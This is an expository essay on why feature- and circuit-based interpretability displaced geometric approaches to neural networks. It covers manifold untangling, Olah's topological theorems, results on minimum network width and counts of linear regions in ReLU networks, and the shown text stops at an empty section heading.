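# Why feature- and circuit-based interpretability displaced the geometric programme

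## Background: neurons, directions, manifolds and linear regions

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the numbers in the chain until the network does some task well, but nobody writes down the rules that result. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules by working out what a trained network has learned and how it gets from an input to an output.

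In the 2010s, several groups studied neural networks through geometry. They asked how a network bends and stretches its data, how many flat pieces it divides the input space into, and how the shape of the data changes from layer to layer. After about 2018, most people trying to interpret particular trained networks turned to directions, features and circuits instead. Since 2024, curved geometry has returned within this newer work. "The geometric programme" is a convenient label for the older research, which had no common leader or plan and never stopped.

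### What a layer computes

A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The multiplication and addition form an affine map. Without the nonlinearity, any number of stacked layers would amount to a single affine map. Many networks use the rectifier, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Others use smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh.

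Each entry of a layer's output is the activation of one neuron (or unit). A layer of n neurons therefore turns every input into n numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's n-dimensional activation space.

A direction in that space is a linear combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case, a direction along one axis. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the circuits programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) preferred directions to neurons as the general unit because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. They suspected that networks spread features over several neurons to save space, an arrangement they called superposition.

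The axes matter more in some parts of a network than in others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a ReLU acts on each axis separately and so makes the axes special. In a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, no operation singles out the axes, so a feature may lie along any direction.

Researchers define "feature" in different ways. For Olah and colleagues, a feature is a scalar function of the input, in practice a direction, and a meaningful feature responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the term (neurons, directions, the entries of a learned dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit) and notes that a researcher can intervene on all of them. Barez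 and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a feature is any geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. A curved surface can meet this definition, though it would not have counted as a feature in 2020, so part of the later "return" of geometry is a change in what the word means.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, with the length along a direction giving the concept's intensity. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak form covers only some. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights connecting them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

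The geometric vocabulary is older. A manifold is a set of points that looks locally like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, though it may curve overall. Photographs of an object under a slowly brightening lamp trace a curve through the space of all possible images. Varying the object's position as well produces a surface. Neuroscientists use the word more loosely. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) concede that noise and sparse sampling often make the "manifolds" in real recordings clouds of points, which are not manifolds in the mathematical sense.

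Linear regions occur in networks built from ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and as long as none of them switches, the network acts as a single affine map. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network's function is linear. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) treats each region as a polyhedron, a body with flat sides.

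### One small network, described twice

Take a single input, the number x, and two classes. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B consists of two intervals, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, so that A sits between its halves. One neuron cannot do the job. As x grows its activation moves in only one direction (or stays put), so any threshold on it picks out everything to one side of some point, and no such half-line holds both parts of B without A. Two neurons are enough:

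h1 = ReLU(x − 1/2)

h2 = ReLU(−x − 1/2)

For x in A, the quantity inside each ReLU is at most 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Both units therefore output zero, so the whole class maps to (0, 0).

| Input x | Class | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −2/3 | B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| −1/3 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | B | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 1 | B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

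Every point of B has h1 + h2 of at least 1/6, so the line h1 + h2 = 1/12 separates the classes.

Geometrically, the layer collapses the interval between −1/2 and 1/2 to a point and bends the number line to a right angle there, with one arm along the horizontal axis and the other up the vertical. Class A, which lay between the two halves of B, now sits in the corner, where a diagonal line can separate it from B. Adding the two activations completes the fold, since h1 + h2 equals ReLU(|x| − 1/2), which has the same value for x and −x. Montúfar and colleagues use "folding" in this sense, for a map that sends separate parts of its domain to the same output. Their simplest example takes the absolute value of both coordinates of a plane, which lays all four quadrants on top of one another.

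The feature account starts from the units. The first detects "x above 1/2" and the second "x below −1/2". The direction (1, 1) represents "x is more than 1/2 away from zero", which neither neuron represents alone. The weights into and out of the two units form a circuit that computes a logical OR. This account also suggests an experiment. The input x = 0.9 gives (0.4, 0) and the answer B, and setting h1 to zero by hand changes the answer to A. For x = −0.9, the same intervention does not change the answer because h1 is already zero.

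A geometer could also have predicted both outcomes, since zeroing h1 pushes the horizontal arm into the corner. With two neurons, each account follows from the other, so there is little reason to prefer either. But nobody can draw a curve in a space of several thousand dimensions, so in a large layer the geometer has to rely on summaries of the whole layer, such as a count, a dimension or a radius. Someone who reads features can still examine one unit at a time, provided that each unit means one thing. Polysemantic neurons violate that condition, and much of the later feature work tries to restore it.

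Chris Olah, later the lead writer of *Zoom In*, used the same intervals in his blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), but with smooth units instead of ReLUs. The first unit fires above −1/2 and the second above 1/2. If their outputs range from 0 to 1, the number line becomes a curve that runs from near (0, 0), through the area around (1, 0), to near (1, 1). Class A occupies the middle of the curve, and no two inputs map to the same point. Olah first described the result geometrically, as a curve on which a line can separate the classes, and then added that an input that fires the first unit but not the second must belong to A. He based the post's theorems, about data that narrow networks cannot separate, on the geometric description.

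### Three geometric strands

The same toy network shows what each geometric tradition looked at.

Work on manifolds and topology tracked the shape of each class through the network. Class B begins as two pieces and becomes one, the interval from 1/6 to 1/2, after the final addition. Betti numbers count the connected pieces of a shape and its holes of each dimension. A homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, preserves these numbers because it can stretch and bend a shape but cannot tear it or merge its parts. ReLU layers can merge points, as the collapse of class A shows.

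Other researchers counted linear regions. The toy network has three, with borders at −1/2 and 1/2, which is the most that two borders can create on a line. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio began this work with *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), which compared how many regions deep and shallow networks with the same number of units can produce.

Measures of how easily a later stage could tell objects apart came from neuroscience. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) treated all of a layer's responses to one kind of object as an object manifold. They estimated its radius and dimension, and asked how many randomly labelled manifolds per neuron a flat surface can still separate. In the toy network, the width of class A shrinks from 2/3 to zero, which is the most favourable case possible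 for separation.

The geometric work and the feature work overlapped, and a researcher choosing a topic in spring 2020 could have picked either from the current literature. Barez and colleagues trace the study of interpretable units back to Hinton's work of 1986, and among modern examples they cite Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 visualised what the filters of an image classifier had learned. Olah's post and the paper by Montúfar and colleagues appeared the same year. Olah began to trace neurons through their weights in 2018. Hanin and Rolnick were still studying region counts in 2019, in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. Cohen and colleagues published on 6 February 2020, and *Zoom In* followed on 10 March.

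### What "displaced" means

The claim that features and circuits displaced geometry applies only to work that aims to explain particular trained networks, not to all deep learning theory. Theorists still study region counts, as in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), and *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) uses object manifolds. In neuroscience, use of the geometric approach has if anything grown. The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes population dynamics as a common language for neurophysiology, computational modelling and neurotechnology.

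The change shows in the methods researchers use to explain a language model's answers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) name sparse dictionary learning, which produces a list of directions, as the field's most popular unsupervised method for decomposing a network. They mention region-based theory only briefly, as one of several bodies of theory that interpretability has yet to use.

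### Three candidate explanations

The geometric programme may have been displaced because it gave researchers no meaningful units. A region count or a manifold's radius describes a whole layer or a whole class and cannot be broken down into parts that someone can name. If so, people who worked with geometric tools for years should report that they could not say what any part of a network was for, and the names that others gave to directions should still fit on new inputs. A curved structure with nameable positions, such as a ring on which each point stands for an hour of the day, would be evidence against this explanation.

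Sharkey and colleagues offer ambiguous evidence for this explanation. They write that spline theory, which describes a network through its affine pieces, and several other theories of generalisation have either not yielded objects that interpretability can easily use or not been linked to interpretability at all. The first possibility supports the explanation, but the second might only mean that nobody has worked on the link.

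The second explanation is that geometry offered nothing to intervene on. Olah and colleagues emphasised that circuits do, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. A description that permits no such test is hard to disprove or use. This differs from the complaint about units, because a pattern can be easy to name even if changing it has no effect on the output. The timing would support this explanation if each method spread after someone had used it to change a network's behaviour, and if geometric methods gained readers once they allowed the same. It would count against the explanation if directions had become popular well before anyone could steer with them. In the recent literature, Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in the definition of a feature, so the observation that features respond to intervention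 is partly true by definition.

The geometric programme may instead have declined because it attracted fewer people and less money. Newcomers go where there are jobs, grants, courses, software and venues that will publish them, and a field that has these can outgrow a rival with equally good ideas. Evidence for this explanation would be hiring and funding in interpretability that grew faster than its results, or useful geometric findings that interpretability researchers didn't use. Researchers with secure jobs and training in both approaches were freer than most to stay with geometry, so if they also left, money is a poor explanation for their choice.

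All three explanations may be partly right, and they reinforce one another, since a method that produces striking interventions also attracts funders. The order of events and the revival after 2024 can help to distinguish them. If curved geometry came back when researchers tied it to concepts they could name and behaviour they could change, the earlier lack of such connections probably mattered. A revival that owed more to the field's growth, with enough people to try neglected ideas, would suggest that there had been too few researchers.

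## Classification as untangling manifolds, 2007 to 2014

Neuroscientists described recognition as untangling several years before deep networks became the standard tool for classifying images. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) asked how a primate can recognize an object after one glimpse when it almost never sees the same image twice. The pattern a face makes on the retina changes whenever the face turns, comes closer or is lit differently.

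### Object manifolds in the visual system

About a million retinal ganglion cells carry the eye's output to the brain. If the firing rate of each cell is one coordinate, the response to a single image is a point in a million-dimensional space. As a face turns from side to side and nods, the point moves over a curved two-dimensional surface. Changes in size, position and lighting add more dimensions, but the total is still far below a million. DiCarlo and Cox called the full surface, which covers every image the face could produce, the face's object manifold.

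DiCarlo and Cox generated images of two model faces, Joe and Sam, at 120 by 120 pixels, with mild changes of pose, position, scale and lighting. Each face's images formed a manifold in the space of pixels. A neuron can add up its inputs with different weights and fire if the total passes a threshold. This corresponds to dividing the space with a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. The neuron distinguishes the faces correctly if all of Joe's images fall on one side and all of Sam's on the other. In pixel space, the two manifolds did not cross, but they wound around each other so closely that no hyperplane could separate them. DiCarlo and Cox compared them to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The retina has the information that distinguishes Joe from Sam, but in a form that a single hyperplane cannot separate.

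Recognition then consists of changing the format. DiCarlo and Cox conceded that one could equally describe recognition as a search for a very complicated decision function on the retinal image, and that the two descriptions differ largely in terminology. They preferred their own because it fits the anatomy, in which signals pass through a series of areas from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex.

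DiCarlo and Cox's main evidence came from an experiment with collaborators on about 200 IT neurons. Linear classifiers could read an object's category from the neurons' firing rates within 300 milliseconds of the image's appearance, despite changes in the object's position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did little better, and the same linear classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. If the simulation resembled V1, the success therefore depended on the format of the IT activity rather than on the classifier. The paper's pictures of flat manifolds in IT are weaker evidence, because they came from 500 simulated neurons whose responses DiCarlo and Cox had specified in advance. They admitted that they did not know how to compute such responses from real images.

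Textbooks of the time described the ideal IT neuron as one that responds to a single object in any pose or position. A population of such neurons would shrink each manifold to a point, much as the small ReLU network above collapsed class A, so it would identify the object but lose its pose. DiCarlo and Cox argued that the brain does better to flatten the manifolds, so that Joe and Sam occupy separate sheets with their poses lined up. One direction across the sheets then gives identity, and another along them gives pose. Real IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in an object's position or size, which the textbook view would treat as a defect but which helps preserve pose in this scheme. The scheme also works for more than two objects. DiCarlo and Cox built a seven-dimensional example in which hyperplanes can separate each of five flat manifolds from the others, while a different view of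 the same space lines up their poses.

A flattened manifold thus has coordinates that a person can name, and a separating hyperplane defines a direction in activation space perpendicular to it. Feature researchers later used both concepts, but DiCarlo and Cox drew the opposite lesson about method. They wrote that studying the response properties of single IT neurons is "akin to studying feathers to understand flight", and they wanted neuroscientists to measure how far each area's whole population had untangled the manifolds.

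How the brain untangles the manifolds remained speculative. DiCarlo and Cox suggested that it spreads the data over a larger space (V1 has roughly 100 times as many neurons as there are retinal ganglion cells) and tunes its neurons to the images that occur most often in the world. They also thought the brain could learn from timing, since images seen moments apart usually show the same object and so belong to the same manifold. Experiments in their laboratory and elsewhere had shown that changing the order in which people see images changes their recognition in predictable ways. The untangling account therefore did suggest an intervention, but on the viewer's experience rather than on the activity of chosen neurons. Sixteen years later, *Simple and complex cells revisited* (2023) still called it unclear how the visual system produces the IT representation.

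Artificial networks are easier to measure than brains. Cohen and colleagues estimated the dimension and radius of object manifolds in the image classifier AlexNet. From the early layers to the last feature layer, the average dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. An untrained copy of the network showed very little of this change, so most of it came from learning.

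### Olah's theorems

Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, published on 6 April 2014, applied a similar picture to artificial networks, where one can write down each layer and prove what it does. Olah began with the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. One reason to believe it is that images trace continuous curves as an object moves or the light changes. He also cited a finding by Carlsson and colleagues that small patches of natural images form a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. If the hypothesis is right, a classifier has to separate tangled manifolds.

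His first theorem concerns a layer that computes tanh(Wx + b), with as many outputs as inputs. If the matrix W is non-singular, meaning that it has an inverse, the layer is a homeomorphism. The proof takes the layer's three operations in turn:

1. Multiplication by W is continuous, and so is multiplication by its inverse.
2. Subtracting b undoes the addition of b.
3. The function tanh is continuous and always rising, so each value between −1 and 1 comes from exactly one number, and the way back is continuous too.

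A composition of homeomorphisms is a homeomorphism, so the result holds at any depth. Olah cautioned about domain and range, because tanh maps the whole space into a cube and its inverse exists only on that cube. The theorem also holds for sigmoid and softplus layers, but not for ReLU layers, which can merge points.

Olah illustrated a consequence of the theorem with a disc inside a ring, the shape made by rotating the intervals of the earlier toy example about zero. Class A contains the points in the plane less than 1/3 from the origin, and class B contains those between 2/3 and 1 from it. Olah claimed that a network of any depth needs a layer of at least three units to classify these points.

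If every layer has two units and a non-singular weight matrix, then every layer is a homeomorphism. The image of B therefore still surrounds the image of A at the output, where the network has to separate them with a line. A straight path from any point in the image of A, heading directly away from that line, must cross the image of B, so part of B lies on the same side of the line as A.

If some layer has a singular matrix, the first such layer flattens the plane along some direction, so all points on any line parallel to that direction get the same output. The line through a point of A in that direction also meets B, so a point of A and a point of B get the same output, and no later layer can separate them.

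A third unit solves this problem. Three ReLU units can each measure how far a point lies beyond one side of an equilateral triangle whose sides just touch the disc. All three output zero on the disc. The triangle's corners are exactly 2/3 from the centre, so every point of the ring lies outside the triangle and activates at least one unit. The sum of the three activations is therefore zero on A and positive on B.

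Olah's two-unit network learned a poor solution but still classified 80% of the points correctly. That figure is hard to judge because he did not give the proportions of the two classes. The ring has five times the area of the disc, so if he spread the points at uniform density, a network that classified every point as part of the ring would have scored 83%. If the classes were the same size, 80% would be well above the 50% expected from guessing.

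Olah doubted that the images of cats completely surround the images of dogs. He thought it more plausible that the two sets are linked, and gave the example of two tori (doughnut-shaped surfaces) joined like links in a chain. Stretching cannot separate them in three dimensions, but it can in four. Part of one torus can be shifted along the fourth dimension and moved past the other without touching it, much as a bridge carries one road over another. Olah also cited a result that 2n + 2 dimensions are enough to untangle any n-dimensional manifolds, which gives four dimensions for closed curves (n = 1).

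To connect networks with knot theory, Olah first proved that a layer's effect on the data amounts to an ambient isotopy if W is non-singular, the layer has more than one unit, and one may reorder its neurons. An ambient isotopy is a continuous deformation of the surrounding space that is a homeomorphism at every moment. Reordering is needed because W may have a negative determinant, and swapping two neurons makes the determinant positive. The matrices with positive determinants form a connected set, so the identity matrix can change continuously into W without ever becoming singular. The offset is then added gradually as x + tb, with t rising from 0 to 1. Finally, (1 − t)x + tσ(x), where σ is the activation function, turns the identity into σ and remains one-to-one throughout.

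So if a network with three units in every layer can separate two shapes that look linked, they were not actually linked. Olah left open whether such a network can in principle separate every pair of unlinked shapes.

### Layers designed to move manifolds

Olah concluded that standard layers are badly suited to this work. One alternative in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* was a layer that learns a vector field and pushes each point along it. His example with two anchor points was

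F(x) = (v0 f0(x) + v1 f1(x)) / (1 + f0(x) + f1(x))

where f0 and f1 are Gaussian bumps and v0 and v1 are the vectors for the push. Points near an anchor move along its vector, and points far from both hardly move. Olah suggested using training examples as the anchors but reported no network trained with such a layer.

He did try the other proposal, which replaced the final linear classifier with k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), a method that labels a point from the labelled examples closest to it. He thought linear separability might be too much to require of a network. k-NN requires only that points of the same class lie close together.

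For the test, he trained two-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until their test error was 1%. He then removed the softmax layer, which converts the final activations into class probabilities, and ran k-NN on the representation beneath it. The error consistently fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so this meant ten to twenty fewer mistakes out of about a hundred.

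Olah also trained networks directly for k-NN, which is possible because weighting each neighbour by 1/distance makes the result differentiable. He classified the examples in one small batch by their distances to those in another. Even his more sophisticated architectures reached only 4 to 5% error, several times worse than the ordinary networks. He had put little effort into tuning, so the trial is weak evidence of what the method could achieve, but it gave people who built classifiers no reason to switch.

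### ReLUs, accuracy and wide layers

The disc-and-ring proof does not cover ReLU networks, and the earlier toy network separated its intervals because a ReLU layer can collapse a class. Even so, two ReLUs per layer are not enough for the disc. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, proved that ReLU networks with d inputs and at most d units per layer cannot approximate every continuous function, at any depth. With d + 1 units per layer, they can approximate any continuous function with a single output.

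Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, extended the negative half of this result to a broad family of activations, including ReLUs and sigmoids. He tilted the flat half of the ReLU slightly, which makes it one-to-one, and adjusted any singular matrix by a tiny amount. The network up to its last hidden layer then becomes a homeomorphism onto its image, and every decision boundary must be unbounded. He showed that the boundaries remain unbounded as the tilt shrinks to zero, so a closed boundary around the disc is impossible.

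*Topological properties of basins of attraction* (Beise and Dias Da Cruz, 2020) gives a more direct argument. It applies to networks no wider than their input, with one output and any continuous activation that never decreases. Over any bounded region, the output of such a network takes its highest and lowest values on the region's edge. A circle lying within the ring encloses the disc. If the output is above the threshold everywhere on that circle, it is also above the threshold throughout the disc, and the network gives both classes the same label. Olah's conclusion therefore holds even where his proof fails. The result does not apply to the toy network, which had two units for a one-dimensional input. Within these limits, the choice of activation still affects what a layer does to the data. In later experiments using Betti numbers, ReLU networks simplified topology faster than tanh networks.

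These theorems guarantee that a narrow network makes some errors, but not that it makes many. Johnson trained a network with six two-unit layers to separate a disc from a ring in TensorFlow Playground, a browser demonstration. Its decision boundary bent almost all the way around the disc, leaving a narrow gap. A network with a single layer of three units easily closed the loop.

The neck can be arbitrarily thin. Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that ReLU networks can approximate any function, with error measured as an average over the input region, if their width is the largest of the number of inputs, the number of outputs and two. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved the same for a much larger class of activations, including tanh and sigmoid, in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable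 activation functions*. For the disc and ring, the required width is two. A deep enough network with two units per layer can therefore get as close to 100% accuracy as anyone wants on evenly spread points without solving the topological problem. Olah's 80% came from a network with one hidden layer, so it doesn't show what deeper networks can do.

Olah had expected that a network could reach high accuracy by stretching the tangled parts so thin that very little data remained caught in them. The output would then change very steeply in the stretched regions. He connected this with the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that slight changes to an image can make a good classifier fail, and suggested penalising steep derivatives during training. He also suspected that stretching was a dead end. Training already tends to get stuck in poor solutions, he reasoned, so an architecture that cannot truly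 solve the problem is likely to perform badly. The approximation theorems do not settle whether he was right, because they show only that good narrow networks exist, not that training finds them or that small changes to the input leave their accuracy intact.

A training set is also only a finite sample from the manifolds. As Shin and colleagues recall from earlier work, any finite set of inputs can be projected onto a line without any two coinciding, so the width needed to memorise the set doesn't grow with the input dimension. Links or rings among the classes therefore can't prevent a narrow network from fitting its training data, and are an obstruction only to separating the continuous manifolds themselves.

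Practical networks are rarely narrow in the relevant sense. Olah wrote that his examples would be quite easy for wider networks. Cohen and colleagues measured a dimension of about 80 in AlexNet's early layers. With that as a rough value for n, the formula 2n + 2 gives 162 units, far fewer than the 4,096 in each of AlexNet's large fully connected layers. The comparison is loose because their dimension is a statistical estimate and not the n of the theorem. Extra connections also reduce the width needed. Hanin and Sellke pointed out that hidden layers one unit wide are enough if every layer also receives the outputs of all the earlier ones.

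### Width and cats

The topological account explains why width matters. If the layers are too narrow for the shapes in the data, an engineer can know before training begins that no choice of weights will separate those shapes completely and that adding layers will not help.

The account is much less informative about a trained network. Rotating the triangle in the three-unit solution by any angle gives another network that separates the disc from the ring. Its units detect different things, but the topology of the data is the same at every stage. Likewise, one network might recognise cats by their ears and another by the sofas people photograph them on. If both separate cats from dogs, the homeomorphism and isotopy theorems apply equally to both and don't reveal the difference. To discover it, a researcher would have to alter the ears or the sofa, or the activations that respond to them,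 and topology does not indicate which activations those are. This is evidence for both the first explanation of the shift (no meaningful units) and the second (nothing to intervene on), at least where topology is concerned.

This objection applies less to DiCarlo and Cox's approach, because a hyperplane that separates cats from everything else gives a direction for "cat". But the experimenter has to provide the label first, and the direction alone does not explain how earlier layers compute it.

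Olah's method also depended on seeing what the layers did. In *Visualizing Representations*, a 2015 follow-up, he wrote that low-dimensional networks are easy to reason about because one can look at their representations, but that neural networks are usually not low-dimensional. A decade later, in a discussion of the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), he reported that he had made little progress with topology.

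## Counting the linear regions of ReLU networks, 2013 to 2019

Olah's homeomorphism theorem did not cover ReLU networks, which were then coming into wide use. Theorists instead studied these networks through their linear regions, which they could count. Anyone with the weights could also write down the exact affine map for each region.

### From on/off patterns to polytopes

Take a network with two hidden layers and a particular input x. Let D1 be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, and let D2 do the same for the second layer. Multiplying by D1 and D2 then has the same effect as applying the ReLUs, so the output is

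f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

While no neuron switches, D1 and D2 stay constant, and the right-hand side multiplies out to one matrix times x plus one constant vector.

The inputs that share a pattern fill a convex polytope:

1. A first-layer neuron is on wherever w·x + b is positive, which is one side of a hyperplane.
2. With the first layer's pattern fixed, the quantity inside each second-layer ReLU is an affine function of x. Within that pattern, each second-layer neuron is therefore also on at one side of a hyperplane and off at the other.
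3. The same argument works for every later layer. The inputs that meet all the conditions form an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex, though it may extend to infinity.

Three neurons are enough to show how a neuron's border bends where it meets the border of an earlier neuron. Let u = ReLU(x1) and v = ReLU(x2), and let the output be w = ReLU(u + v − 1). The borders of u and v are the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. The border of w follows the line x1 + x2 = 1 where u and v are both on, the vertical line x1 = 1 where v is off, and the horizontal line x2 = 1 where u is off. It therefore bends at (1, 0), where it meets the border of v, and at (0, 1), where it meets the border of u.

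Three neurons have eight possible patterns, but only seven occur here, because w cannot be on when u and v are both off. The output is zero in the four patterns where w is off, so these form a single linear piece and the function has four pieces in total. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the regions where the seven patterns occur activation regions and the four pieces linear regions, and complain that much of the literature confuses the two. Activation regions are always convex, but linear regions need not be. For most choices of weights, the two counts are nearly equal.

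### Why depth multiplies the maximum

Theorists wanted to know why deep networks often work better than shallow ones. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* reduced the shallow case to the classical problem of how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut a space into.

With eight ReLUs in one layer and a two-dimensional input, the hyperplanes are eight lines. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into at most k segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. Eight lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 37 regions. The general formula, a sum of binomial coefficients, gives the same total as 1 + 8 + 28.

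Now put the same eight units into two layers of four. Montúfar and colleagues used the first layer to fold the plane. Two units can compute

t(x1) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(2x1 − 2)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 as x1 goes on to 2. The other two units do the same for x2. Together they fold a square of side 2 into quarters and lay all four on the unit square. The second layer then has four lines across the unit square, which cut it into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. Unfolding the square copies the pattern into every quarter, which makes 4 × 11 = 44 regions.

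The general lower bound, for L layers of n_1 to n_L units on an input of n_0 dimensions, is

⌊n_1/n_0⌋^n_0 × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n_0⌋^n_0 × (regions that n_L hyperplanes can cut from n_0-dimensional space)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At eight units, depth adds little, but the gap widens quickly:

| ReLU units, two-dimensional input | One layer, maximum | Layers of four, lower bound on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
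| 8 | 37 | 44 |
| 16 | 137 | 704 |
| 40 | 821 | 2,883,584 |

Each extra layer of four units multiplies the lower bound on the number of linear regions by four, compared with two in the earlier bound of Pascanu and his co-authors. A ReLU network with N units has at most 2^N regions, since its units have only that many on/off patterns.

Montúfar and colleagues treated the number of regions as a measure of a network's flexibility. In one example, they trained a network with a single layer of 20 units and another with two layers of 10, and the deeper one followed the target boundary more closely. But the large counts depend on carefully chosen weights. They argued that nearby weights also give large counts, because every region has some volume and so survives a small enough change to the weights. They conceded that the chance of getting such weights at random might be very small.

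### Networks as splines

The counting papers concentrated on how many maps a network could have. Balestriero and Baraniuk wanted to describe the maps themselves, and borrowed the language of splines, functions assembled from simple pieces. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, built networks from max-affine splines, which have the form

s(x) = max over r of (a_r · x + b_r)

ReLUs, max-pooling (which keeps the largest activation in a group) and the absolute value (the maximum of −u and u) are all max-affine splines, meaning that each is the maximum of a set of affine functions. Fitting an ordinary spline requires choosing both the pieces and the borders between them, but in a max-affine spline the slopes and offsets of the pieces also determine the borders, because each piece applies wherever it is the highest. Training a network therefore changes the pieces and their borders together.

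A layer consists of several such splines side by side. A stack of layers remains piecewise affine, but negative weights usually prevent it from being a single maximum of affine functions. For any input, the network's scores before the final softmax are

f(x) = A[x] x + B[x]

where the brackets mean that A and B depend on the region containing x. In an image classifier, each row of A[x] is a template for one class, with one weight per pixel. The network multiplies the image by each template, adds up the products and an offset, and picks the class with the highest total. Balestriero and Baraniuk worked out the formula for convolutional and residual networks, so the theory covered leading image classifiers of the time.

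This work also led to a training penalty that pushes the templates of different classes towards being orthogonal. The penalty was reported to improve accuracy and reduce overfitting on three standard image sets (SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100). Geometry did suggest an intervention here, but on the training objective rather than the activations of a finished network.

### Trained networks stay far below the maximum

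*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists eleven papers from 2014 to 2019 that followed Pascanu and his co-authors in bounding the number of linear regions. Most concerned the maximum number a network can have. Hanin and Rolnick instead studied how many regions a network has when its weights haven't been chosen to produce many.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* begins with an extreme case due to Telgarsky, a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth that needs only 3n + 4 neurons. With 34 neurons, it has 1,024 teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and offsets removed most of this structure. The regions may still survive a small enough change, as Montúfar and his co-authors had argued.

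Along a straight line through the input space, a border between linear regions occurs wherever a neuron's input crosses its threshold. For one neuron to produce many borders, its input must rise and fall through the threshold many times. That takes steep slopes or closely coordinated weights, and both are rare when the weights are random. On average, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of borders per unit of length, whichever layer it is in, so the total grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than exponentially with depth.

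The second paper extended this to inputs of any dimension d. For a network with N neurons and random weights, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume, in any large enough cube, is at most

(T N)^d / d! if N ≥ d, and 2^N if N ≤ d

The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' responses are and how tightly their offsets cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, though it can affect T in narrow networks. The theorem does not guarantee a low number of regions after training, because training might increase T, so the number was also checked by experiment.

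For a network with three layers of 32 units, the theory predicts about 96 regions along a line through the input space, one per neuron. In networks of this size trained on MNIST digits, the counts stayed close to that throughout training. Randomising some of the labels, which forces a network to memorise, raised the count only slightly.

As a harder test, they trained networks of the same shape for 2,000 epochs to memorise random labels for points in a plane. The predicted number of regions is 96²/2 = 4,608. The count rose as the networks memorised more, but never beyond a small multiple of its starting value, and changing the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights made little difference. A network of this shape can have 16² × 16² × 529 regions, or more than 34 million, by the bound of Montúfar and colleagues. The trained networks therefore had thousands of times fewer regions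 than their architecture allows, even though extra regions would have helped them with the task.

The theorem is much weaker over the full input space of images. MNIST images have 784 pixels, far more than the network's 96 neurons, so the bound is no tighter than the general limit of 2^96. But a single layer of 96 neurons can also reach that limit, so depth could not have increased the maximum here. The evidence against exponential growth comes from lines, planes and inputs with few dimensions.

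Hanin and Rolnick's results undermined region counts as an explanation of why depth helps. If deep and shallow networks with equal numbers of neurons have about the same number of regions in practice, the count can't explain a difference in their performance. Hanin and Rolnick suggested that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by letting them express more functions. The older theorems remain true, and some functions, such as the sawtooth, still need far fewer neurons in a deep network. Region counts also omit the positions of the borders between regions, which can differ greatly between networks with equal counts. The experiments used small, fully connected networks. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional and residual networks but hadn't checked the details.

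### OpenBox, an exact explanation for each region

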